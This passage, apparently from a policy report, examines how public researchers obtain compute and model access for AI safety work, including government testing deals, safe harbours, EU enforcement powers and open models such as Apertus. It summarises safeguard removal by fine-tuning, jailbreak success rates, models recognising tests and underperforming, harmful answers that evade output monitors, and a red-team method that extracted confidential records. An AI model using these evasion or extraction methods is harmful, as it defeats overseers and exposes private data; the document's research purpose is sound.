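NAIRR has relied on company gifts from the start. The cloud company Voltage Park promised it one million H100 GPU-hours (Voltage Park, *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, 2025), enough for 20 awards of 50,000 hours. Such gifts can also stop. In December 2024 the San Diego centre announced a public grant to help researchers use Nvidia's cloud service (Bruch, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*, 2024). By September 2025 NAIRR listed that service as "on pause", along with Amazon's and Google's, and all three were still on pause in January 2026.

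Nvidia made the largest gift for safety research on 14 October 2026, when it pledged computing worth $250 million to Britain over five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. That is about £186 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own British grant, not far below the cost of Isambard-AI. One year's $50 million is worth more than the whole Alignment Project. If a GPU-hour costs $2.50, $50 million would buy 20 million GPU-hours a year, the equivalent of about 2,300 GPUs running continuously.

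Nvidia has limited the gift to research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider British research community, and the rest will go to BOLD, a laboratory led by Oxford; SOFAIR, led by University College London; and Imperial College London. Nvidia will pay for time at British data centres run by its cloud partners. It has not yet agreed on the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms, and it did not say in its announcement who will choose the projects.

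British researchers have good reasons to accept Nvidia's offer. Agent evaluations need a lot of computing. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so a team that embarrasses OpenAI has less to fear from Nvidia than from a developer that supplies its credits. Nvidia has also promised to support reproducible research and safety benchmarks, which suggests that it expects the results to be public.

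The gift could still shape what people study. The planned work includes research with OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents securely, and with an Nvidia reference design called Sentry. If many British groups build their experiments on these tools, they will find it harder to switch to others and may hesitate to publish a serious fault in them. Nvidia also profits when AI companies buy more chips, so a researcher who wanted to show that governments should limit the computing used to train frontier models would be asking Nvidia to subsidise work that could reduce its sales. That subject may not qualify as agent safety anyway.

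Part of the money will return to Nvidia's business, because the gift pays cloud companies that run on Nvidia chips. Nvidia and its partners planned to install up to 120,000 of these chips in Britain by the end of 2026, according to City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal*. Nvidia set the $250 million value itself, so the benefit to researchers depends on the hourly price its partners charge.

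A public body such as UKRI could remove much of the risk by choosing the projects and guaranteeing the right to publish, as long as it secures those terms before any computing time is allocated. The end of the pledge in 2031 would be harder to deal with. University groups that had planned their experiments around free computing would then have to compete for time on Isambard-AI, which also runs on Nvidia chips.

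## What public researchers are allowed to test

A university group with enough computing power can study an open-weight model in full. What it can test on the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic depends on the access each company allows, and companies give some outsiders much more access than others.

### Five kinds of access

Most researchers access commercial models as customers, either by typing questions into a chat window or by paying to use an API, which lets their own programs query the model. With this black-box access, they can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, gives biased advice about job applicants or fails at a long task, and they can run the same test on several companies' models.

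Refusals make it hard to measure a model's dangerous skills. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 hacking tasks, of which it refuses 70, solves 15 and fails 15. If it had tried them all, it might have solved anywhere between 15 and 85. A tester can narrow that range by using a version of the model whose safeguards the company has reduced. Comparing the two versions also shows how much protection the safeguards add.

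A model may underperform even without safeguards. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Further training can sometimes bring out a skill that a model doesn't show when asked.

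Some companies sell fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They could not have found this weakness by asking the model questions. Developers now screen the training examples that customers submit, so a failed attempt to remove safeguards this way may only show that the screening works.

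Researchers with access to a model's internal states can detect problems that they would miss by reading only its answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Panfilov and colleagues, in which models answered harmful requests with text that sounded dangerous but was subtly wrong. These answers fooled every monitor that read only the output, but a simple classifier that used the models' internal activity detected them.

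Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. The full text may include a remark that the prompt could be a test. A company could share this text without releasing the model's parameters, although the text doesn't always include what led to the answer.

Pre-release access lets outside researchers test a model early, but the company may allow them only to query it. They can find faults while the company still has time to fix them, but the company may also change the model after they finish.

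| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it can't answer | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat or paid interface | How does the product behave for customers? How does it compare with others? | What could the model do without safeguards? Why did it behave that way? | Anyone, under the company's terms |
| Interface with safeguards reduced | What is the most dangerous thing the model can do when asked? How much do the safeguards help? | Is the model holding back? How does it treat ordinary customers? | Government institutes and invited evaluators |
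| Ability to retrain | Could a customer remove the safeguards? Does training bring out hidden skills? | Why did the training have that effect? What could someone do with the parameters themselves? | Customers, for some models |
| Internal states and full reasoning | Does the model recognise a test? Does its reasoning contradict its answer? | Do the company's monitoring and procedures work? | Company staff and a few invited evaluators |
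| Access before release | Does the model have faults that should delay its release? | How will people use it? Did later changes add new faults? | Government institutes and invited evaluators |

Brundage and colleagues rate audits on four levels of assurance. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. Auditors would then see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but this isn't yet technically possible.

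### Early access for government institutes

Government institutes get more access than customers because developers choose to give it. On 5 May 2026, US CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and testing before and after a model's release. For national security tests, developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

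OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements of this kind in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that US CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. A change of government can therefore change the terms of testing for the same companies.

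Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI at the same time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes planned work with US CAISI on methods for provoking unexpected behaviour and misuse, including shared datasets and workflows. Microsoft and UK AISI will study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations.

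Microsoft justified working with the two institutes by saying that they and the agencies around them "uniquely" hold the necessary expertise. This is plausible for nuclear weapons or secret intelligence about hackers, but much less so for chatbots in sensitive situations, which university psychologists are well qualified to study.

The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A month later it had still not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outside researchers therefore couldn't tell what the government was asking companies to do or whether it was enough.

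US CAISI has also had trouble making use of its access. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

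The institute has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. Neither group has evidence yet that any finding was changed, but university researchers can't check unpublished results.

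University members of NIST's consortium can still influence guidance. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, members of a consortium task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment commented on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing when US CAISI and two security agencies wrote them. The task group's topic was not covered by the six groups NIST announced in May, and it brings the consortium closer to work on loss of control.

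Private auditors may soon have more access than universities. Six companies that signed a White House accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by the end of January. The companies will choose and pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms for such audits, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor likely to approve of it.

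### What customers may do, and who protects them

University consortia have no general agreements with AI companies like those US CAISI has, so the companies' terms of use bind most consortium members. In 2025 OpenAI's terms forbade users to bypass its safety measures or try to discover how its models work. Anthropic's usage policy forbade users to bypass its safeguards to obtain harmful output unless they had its permission. Both companies also barred customers from using a model's answers to develop competing models.

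These rules have an obvious purpose, but they also cover ordinary safety research. Testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent requires trying to get past its safeguards. A researcher who trains a small model on a commercial model's answers, to study how unwanted behavior spreads, risks the company considering the small model a competitor. Companies rarely sue academics over such work, but they can close an account mid-experiment, and the researcher may lose months of work.

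Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and responsibly report the faults they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the idea.

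Companies struggle to recognise good faith because an honest tester and a criminal may type the same words. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted bodies, including universities and the National AI Research Resource, vouch for researchers. This would suit a national consortium, which already knows its members and could withdraw its support from anyone who abused that trust. It would do less for the independent hackers who find many of the ways round safeguards.

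Brundage and colleagues support narrower safe harbours that would protect only testers who follow established good practice. They also want someone to remain liable when a test causes harm. This caution is sensible for agents, since an agent that a researcher provokes into attacking a computer may damage someone else's.

Researchers have also asked the US government for an exception to the copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office reviews such exceptions every three years. In October 2024 it recommended against a new one for research on generative AI, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from other sources, such as the companies' terms of service. That left the matter to the companies or Congress.

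Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. By the time the safe harbour paper appeared, OpenAI had extended its protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. Developers also offer bounties for ways round their safeguards, but these can carry restrictions. OpenAI required participants in its 2025 GPT-5 biology bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

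The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, contains the broadest promise. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the models that pose the greatest risks, including their full reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test responsibly and follow the company's disclosure procedure. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

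OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. An evaluator who qualifies under the code has a stronger formal right to publish than SecureBio, which needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's risk report. But each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and decides how many are adequate. A company also doesn't have to give evaluators this access if it can show that the model is as safe as another one already on the market.

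### New York's testing centre

New York has set up a university network to test commercial models. On 21 January 2026, Governor Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a SUNY campus. Tom Secunda and other donors gave $30 million, the largest academic gift in the university's history. SUNY added $25 million for capital costs, according to its *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026).

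The January plan was for a research centre at one university. Binghamton and SUNY would search nationally for a leader and affiliated faculty to do technical research on the safety, security and transparency of AI. Hochul stressed AI in public services. SUNY called it the first independent AI research centre at an American public university, but the University of Maryland already led TRAILS, so the claim holds only if TRAILS doesn't count as independent.

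By the launch on 10 November, the plan had grown into a statewide network, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR). *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), on the news site FingerLakes1.com, reports that more than 80 scientists will take part while remaining at their home institutions. The search had not yet produced a permanent head. Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University, are interim co-directors. Both work at private universities, although the centre is based at a public one.

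The remit is broad. The centre will independently test the safety and security of the most advanced models and develop measurements and standards for use by other researchers and policymakers. It will also train researchers, give public officials evidence and apply AI to medicine and infrastructure. It plans to recruit nationally in these fields:

- the mathematical foundations and limits of AI
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
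- the behaviour of complex systems that act on their own
- hardware security and privacy
- interpretability, or how models work, and alignment
- AI for scientific research and biosecurity

In CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, Morrisett gave the example of using formal methods to stop agents from escaping their sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments where they run. The researchers will also examine whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems produce dangerous results or compromise privacy.

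The $30 million gift would cover METR's 2024 spending for more than three and a half years. But if the centre split it equally among 80 scientists over five years, each would get $75,000 a year, about enough for a doctoral student. The state has also promised operating and capital support, and the scientists will use Empire AI's computers. Even so, their universities will probably pay most of their salaries. A part-time network funded this way can do a lot of research, but it would struggle to test a new model in the few days before its release.

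The larger problem is that the centre can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The other launch reports don't mention an agreement with any developer or a legal power to demand access. If Engadget is right, the scientists can query commercial models as customers and run open-weight models on Empire AI's machines, but they can't examine an unreleased model or remove a commercial model's safeguards. Hochul said at the launch that the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word", but the scientists will still have to rely on the companies' word for anything kept private.

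This limit affects some of the centre's work more than the rest. Morrisett's team could develop a better sandbox with open-weight agents and offer it to everyone. The centre could also check a company's published results on a released model. It could not have investigated the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because the agents were running in a company test and the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records.

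New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will give the scientists more information. Large frontier developers must register with a state office by 1 January 2027 and then publish safety frameworks. Developers covered by the law must also release information about their models and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The centre will work with the state office when the state asks. Companies that don't comply may face civil penalties, according to News 12 Westchester's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

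These documents could help testers choose targets. If a company claims that its model can't help an amateur build a weapon, the centre can test that claim by asking the released version for help. But if the model refuses, the scientists can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Hochul plans to propose further AI safety laws. These could give the centre access to models with reduced safeguards, which would help it more than another $30 million.

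### What the European Commission can demand

EU law provides a way to get access to the models themselves. The AI Act puts the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and, under the Act's timetable, could start using its powers on 2 August 2026.

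The Commission can take the following steps:

1. It can require a company to hand over its technical documentation and other information needed to check compliance (Article 91).
2. If that is not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model (Article 92). It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including source code.
3. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.
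4. It can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market (Article 93).

A company that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million. No American institute has comparable power over developers, since US CAISI gets access by agreement.

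University researchers can take part in evaluations as the Commission's experts. A scientific panel of up to 60 specialists, who must be independent of AI providers, can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which may prompt an evaluation. The Commission also pays outside organisations to develop evaluations for it.

However, none of this gives a professor in Munich or Paris a right to inspect a model. The Commission decides when to investigate and whom to appoint. The Act's confidentiality rules also bind the experts it appoints, so they may be unable to publish most of what they learn about a model. They would have more access than New York's scientists but less freedom to publish.

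The EU's Digital Services Act lets academics whom a national regulator has vetted obtain internal data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, and publish their results free of charge. The AI Act has no equivalent. Adding one would let researchers choose their own questions without having to persuade either a company or the AI Office.

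The Commission's powers also apply only to models that companies put on the EU market, so it will mostly examine products that people already use. It will find it much harder to examine a model that an American company is still testing internally, as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have three main reasons for limiting access, and each calls for a different remedy.

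Security is the strongest argument against giving outside researchers access to a model's parameters. Anyone who copies the parameters can keep using the model and remove its safeguards, and each additional person with access gives thieves another way to steal them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A company could also offer an interface that runs outside researchers' experiments on the model's internal states and returns only the measurements, so that the parameters never leave its servers.

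The companies' commercial secrets are harder to judge from outside. A rival can learn from a model's design or use its full reasoning to train another model. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's raw reasoning. Brundage and colleagues propose that another AI system summarise or analyse material that a company won't share directly. This would protect the secret, but the auditor would have to trust the summary or analysis, and METR did not rate its own AI analysts highly in the Hugging Face investigation.

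The main argument against giving researchers models without safeguards is the risk of misuse. A model that answers every question about pathogens would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a careless researcher could lose a password. That risk is a good reason to vet the people who get access and to keep their number small. But it doesn't justify a company withholding a model's full reasoning on harmless tasks, or refusing to tell researchers which version they are testing.

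Companies also often withhold much less sensitive information. Vishwarupe and colleagues list what an outsider would need to check common safety claims. To check a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests, for example, the outsider needs the requests, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. Developers often withhold the requests, and they almost never publish the threshold behind a claim that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025.

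Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to sort such evidence into three tiers. Authors would publish everything safe to publish. They would show dangerous material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary with reasons for the redactions. If they could not share the evidence even in confidence, they would have to weaken their claim and could no longer use it to argue that a model was safe to release.

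The proposal's main strength is that a conference can adopt it without a new law or any company's consent. But it covers only work submitted to a conference, and a company can publish its safety claims in a system card instead. Anthropic already publishes risk reports with some redactions and gives outside reviewers a fuller version. It released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and UK AISI had tested the model independently, but other researchers still could not reproduce the safety results.

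Universities have their own security problem because doctoral students come and go, many labs share machines, and academics build careers on publishing. A company that trusts six METR staff in its own office may reasonably hesitate to give 80 scientists on a dozen campuses the same access. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a federation of secure sites where reviewers could examine confidential material. A consortium could run one such site for all its members, with background checks and machines cut off from the internet, at far lower cost than if each university built its own. Developers would still have to agree to send their models there, or a government would have to require it.

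## Public models as objects of safety research

Researchers do not need a company's permission to study publicly funded models. Switzerland, Japan, the EU and the United States are funding such models. Once a university has downloaded one, nobody can cut off its access or replace the version it is testing, and no company decides what it may publish.

Any open-weight model, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, offers these advantages. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training records. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) adds "open values", meaning that the developers publish the principles they trained the model to follow.

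### What the training data adds

For Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, journalists asked Apertus, the Swiss public model, to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games. It described a thirty-year-old man born in Zurich. A researcher could repeat the question a thousand times with the weights alone and measure the bias. A researcher who also had the training data could count how often it describes engineers as men and check whether the model exaggerates the pattern.

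In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released OLMoTrace, which searches the trillions of words in its models' training data for exact matches to passages in their answers. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but the model may have learned the same thing from many other documents.

Access to training data also lets researchers measure memorisation, which matters for privacy and copyright. If a closed model fails to reproduce a book, an outsider can't tell whether it didn't retain the text or was never trained on it. The Apertus team avoided this problem by planting passages from old books in the training data, some once and others up to 128 times. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they then gave the finished models the start of each passage and compared the continuation with the original. The overlap score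 was about 0.18, the same as for books the team had not planted.

The team had used Goldfish loss, which skips about 2% of the words when scoring the model's predictions during training. The model never learns to predict those words, so when it starts to recite a passage, its output departs from the original text. Under one setting the models also fell into repetitive loops, which could have lowered the overlap score even if they had memorized the text. The team repeated the test with more varied output and got the same result.

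Goldfish loss failed on 22 of 10,672 passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. The method chooses which words to skip by looking at the 50 tokens before them. Web pages break the lines of a famous poem differently, so the method skipped different words in different copies, and the model could learn the whole text by combining the copies. The team could explain the failure only because it knew what was in the data.

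A researcher who wants to prove that some data caused a behaviour has to repeat the training with one change. Repeating the whole Apertus run would take far too much compute, but the Apertus team also ran much smaller experiments, in which it took a model with 1.5 billion parameters, replaced 30% of its training data and trained it on another 100 billion tokens. If compute rises in proportion to parameters and tokens, one such run takes about 860 GPU-hours, so a typical American allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours would cover more than 50. The team ran these experiments to improve benchmark scores, but a safety researcher could use the same design to test whether removing a dataset removes a bias.

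### Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Version 1.5, from July 2026, can also process images and audio and can reason before it answers.

The first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it non-English. The team used only openly available data and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of crawling by AI companies. It applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. It also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and removed the 5% of documents that its classifiers rated most toxic in each of nine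 languages.

The main run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours, without counting failures and downtime. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $15 million. The run used 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations, about two-thirds of the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

The team tested version 1.0 with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests on subjects such as weapons, cybercrime and harassment. The 70-billion-parameter model complied with 10% of the plainly worded requests, and with 36% when the testers added jailbreaks, which are prompts people have written to get past safeguards. The corresponding rates were 25% and 42% for Llama 3.3, which is the same size, and 5% and 9% for EuroLLM 22B, another fully open model.

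Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, so they expect organisations that use the model to add their own filters. They also argue that a model that refuses too much is useless. These are good reasons not to rely on refusals, but EuroLLM's scores show that a fully open model can refuse much more. An organisation that installs Apertus without filters gets less protection than it might expect from a model with a published charter of values.

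In the same tests, Apertus recognised implied insults against social groups in 70% of cases, while every open-weight model it was compared with did so in at least 84%. The team tested safety in only 12 languages, which it acknowledges is far fewer than it trained the models on. Testers checked by hand whether the models would help with weapons or disinformation, and found nothing they thought should delay the release.

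By autumn 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* AI Singapore, a national AI programme, adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because its researchers needed to know exactly what data the model had been trained on.

Outsiders have also tested the safety of Apertus. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026), from the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), tested a system that searches documents and uses Apertus to write answers. On HarmBench, the system's resistance to jailbreaks was only about two percentage points below GPT-5's, but it accepted the premise of politically slanted questions 92.7% of the time. EPFL, one of the model's makers, advertises a joint safety evaluation by UNICC and an EPFL laboratory alongside its announcement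 of the new version, Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi's *Apertus 1.5*. If this is the same study, EPFL took part in evaluating its own model.

### A confidentiality test

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested whether models reveal confidential information. Otroshi Shahreza is a researcher at Idiap, a Swiss institute that is not among the affiliations on either Apertus report. In his scenario, an organisation such as a hospital runs a chatbot for patients. The chatbot's instructions contained invented records for three people, including their diagnoses and social security numbers, and a rule that it must never tell one person about another. He then posed as a logged-in patient trying to get someone else's data.

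He combined five kinds of organisation, three languages for the instructions and six for the questions into 90 scenarios. In each one he asked directly for the other person's data. He also gave the chatbot a wrong social security number or diagnosis and asked it to correct the mistake. The wrong numbers were random, so the model could correct them only by disclosing the real ones. The table shows how often each model disclosed a protected record.

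| Model | Direct request | Wrong value to correct | Wrong value, with a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26% | 96% | 93% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 4% | 95% | 88% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 66% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The stricter rule prohibited the chatbot from confirming, correcting or completing another person's details, even if the user already had a wrong value. It made little difference to Apertus. Both sizes of the model also answered 93% of yes-or-no questions about other people's diagnoses correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. A filter that looks for names and numbers would miss these disclosures because the whole answer is one word.

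Turning on the reasoning mode made the smaller Apertus disclose protected data more often. Without reasoning, it disclosed records in 69% of its replies. With reasoning, 87% of its complete replies contained protected data, either in the answer or in the written reasoning. Sometimes the written reasoning included the secret number, followed by the conclusion that the model must politely refuse. An organisation that stores the reasoning in its logs, or shows it to users, would leak the number even if the model refused.

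Otroshi Shahreza could have done most of this with any open-weight model, but he needed the additional Apertus releases to find out when the problem arose. The developers published a copy of the model after each training stage that followed the initial learning from text. One of these stages aligned the 8-billion-parameter model with their charter. He tested the copies and found that the later stages did not consistently improve safety. No outsider could run this comparison on GPT or Claude, because their developers release only the final versions.

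The written rule was the chatbot's only protection in this test, and a careful hospital would never load other patients' records into a patient's conversation. The result therefore shows that such a rule can't replace access controls, but it doesn't show that organisations already using Apertus leak data. The canton of Ticino, for example, uses it for a different task, translating administrative documents.

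The study also asked models about a Swiss foundation that took about 600 Yenish children from their families between 1926 and 1973, under a programme whose official name describes it as relief work. When asked about the programme by that name, most models described a children's charity. When asked what had happened to Yenish children, the smaller Apertus model mostly described the forced removals. Researchers could search the Apertus training data for the official name to see whether most of the texts that use it repeat the foundation's own account.

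### LLM-jp

Japan's National Institute of Informatics organises LLM-jp, a research community with more than 2,600 participants from universities, companies and research institutions. LLM-jp started releasing models in 2023, and the education ministry funds its work on transparent and reliable AI. In April 2026 it released LLM-jp-4 in two sizes, according to the institute's *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"*. The smaller model has 8.6 billion parameters, and the larger has about 32 billion but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, so it needs less computation to run.

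The institute trained both models on about 12 trillion tokens, including web pages, government and parliamentary documents, and text written by other AI models. It chose data that others can also obtain, and consulted the Open Source AI Definition, a published standard for what counts as open. Japanese made up only about 700 billion of the 19.5 trillion tokens it collected for the main stage of training, or less than 4%. The institute has promised to release its own data for the later stages gradually, so outsiders can't yet reconstruct the whole process. It trained the models on a national supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, but did not state the GPU-hours or cost in its announcement.

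The institute's announcement also contains no safety scores. According to the announcement, the larger model scored 7.82 out of 10 on a test of Japanese conversation, compared with 7.29 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. LLM-jp does have a safety working group, and the community produced *AnswerCarefully* (2025), a dataset for making models' answers in Japanese safer. Japanese researchers can therefore train and test models on Japanese examples without relying on translated English ones, which may miss local laws or insults.

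LLM-jp also built a tool that uses a commercial AI model to grade other models' answers. According to *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), GPT-4's safety grades had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.68 with people's, so they account for only about a third to just under half of the variation in human judgments. This level of agreement may be enough to compare two very different models on thousands of answers, but it is too weak to certify that a model is safe. Using a commercial model as the grader also makes a public project dependent on a company that can change or withdraw the model.

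The older Japanese models may be the most useful ones for safety researchers. With its *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and Instruct3*, the National Institute of Informatics completed a set of eight models, from 150 million to 172 billion parameters, that it had trained on the same data. Researchers can give all eight the same test and see whether a failure grows or shrinks with size. Comparing unrelated models this way would mix the effects of size and training data.

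### Public money in Europe and the United States

The EU supports a larger group of developers through OpenEuroLLM, a separate project from EuroLLM. It began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres, led by Charles University in Prague. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. The partners plan to develop fully open models for all the EU's official languages, mainly for businesses and public services to build on.

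In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years, $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia, for Ai2, which makes the Olmo models in the confidentiality test. The grant is for open models that help scientists in other fields, though safety research also benefits. It makes Nvidia a major funder of a public project that releases some of the best material for studying how training shapes a model.

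Most university groups can't run large open models because the models don't fit on the machines available to them. The biggest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs more than ten H100 chips. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University in Boston, which NSF is funding with $9 million, runs such models for academics on shared chips. Using an ordinary computer, a researcher writes an experiment with the facility's free software, sends it over the internet and gets the measurements back. The experiment can read the numbers inside a chosen layer, or change them while the model is answering to test whether that layer causes a behaviour.

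The facility shows that the software for such remote experiments works, which is encouraging for anyone who wants AI companies to offer the same. But it runs only models that anyone can download, so it has not had to keep a model secret.

### How far the results carry over

Public models are much weaker than the best commercial ones. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo in 2026 that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. This is one engineer's estimate, but his firm has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. If the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every seven months, as in METR's first study, an agent two years ahead could handle tasks about eleven times as long.

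In the Apertus team's own results, the 70-billion-parameter version 1.0 also trailed Llama 3.3, scoring 31% against 60% on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing would score 25%. Version 1.5 is better, especially at mathematics when its reasoning mode is on. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, and according to CSCS (2026), one of the project's leaders said that Apertus was not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

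Results from Apertus can't show whether GPT or Claude could help someone make a biological weapon, because Apertus is very weak at the science. The same applies to breaking into a well-defended computer or working alone for a day. Nobody could use Apertus to reproduce the Hugging Face break-in either. It is less clear whether results on deception apply to stronger models, because a detector that catches a weak model hiding a skill may miss a stronger one that hides it in other ways.

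Capability matters much less for other questions. The explanation for Goldfish loss's failure on Shakespeare concerns how the method chooses words, and it would apply to a larger model trained the same way. Retraining can remove safeguards from both weak and strong models, as Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5. Researchers can also use public models to check whether a test gives the same score twice, or whether an automatic grader agrees with people.

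Comparing the two sizes of Apertus suggests that knowledge and skill reduce some failures but not others. The larger model disclosed 4% of records on direct request, against 26% for the smaller one, and gave a misleading account of the Yenish removals 22% of the time, against 75%. But when Otroshi Shahreza asked the models to correct a wrong value, both disclosed the real one about 95% of the time. Google's Gemma 4 almost never did so, even in a version with only 12 billion parameters, which suggests that the difference comes from training. Researchers can use a finding about Apertus to decide what to test on a commercial model, but they still have to run the test.

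In the UNICC study, the system accepted the slanted premise 92.7% of the time overall, but only 53% of the time on questions it could demonstrably answer correctly. Much of the problem may therefore be missing knowledge, which better models would reduce. The rest looks like a tendency to agree with the user, which could persist in more knowledgeable models.

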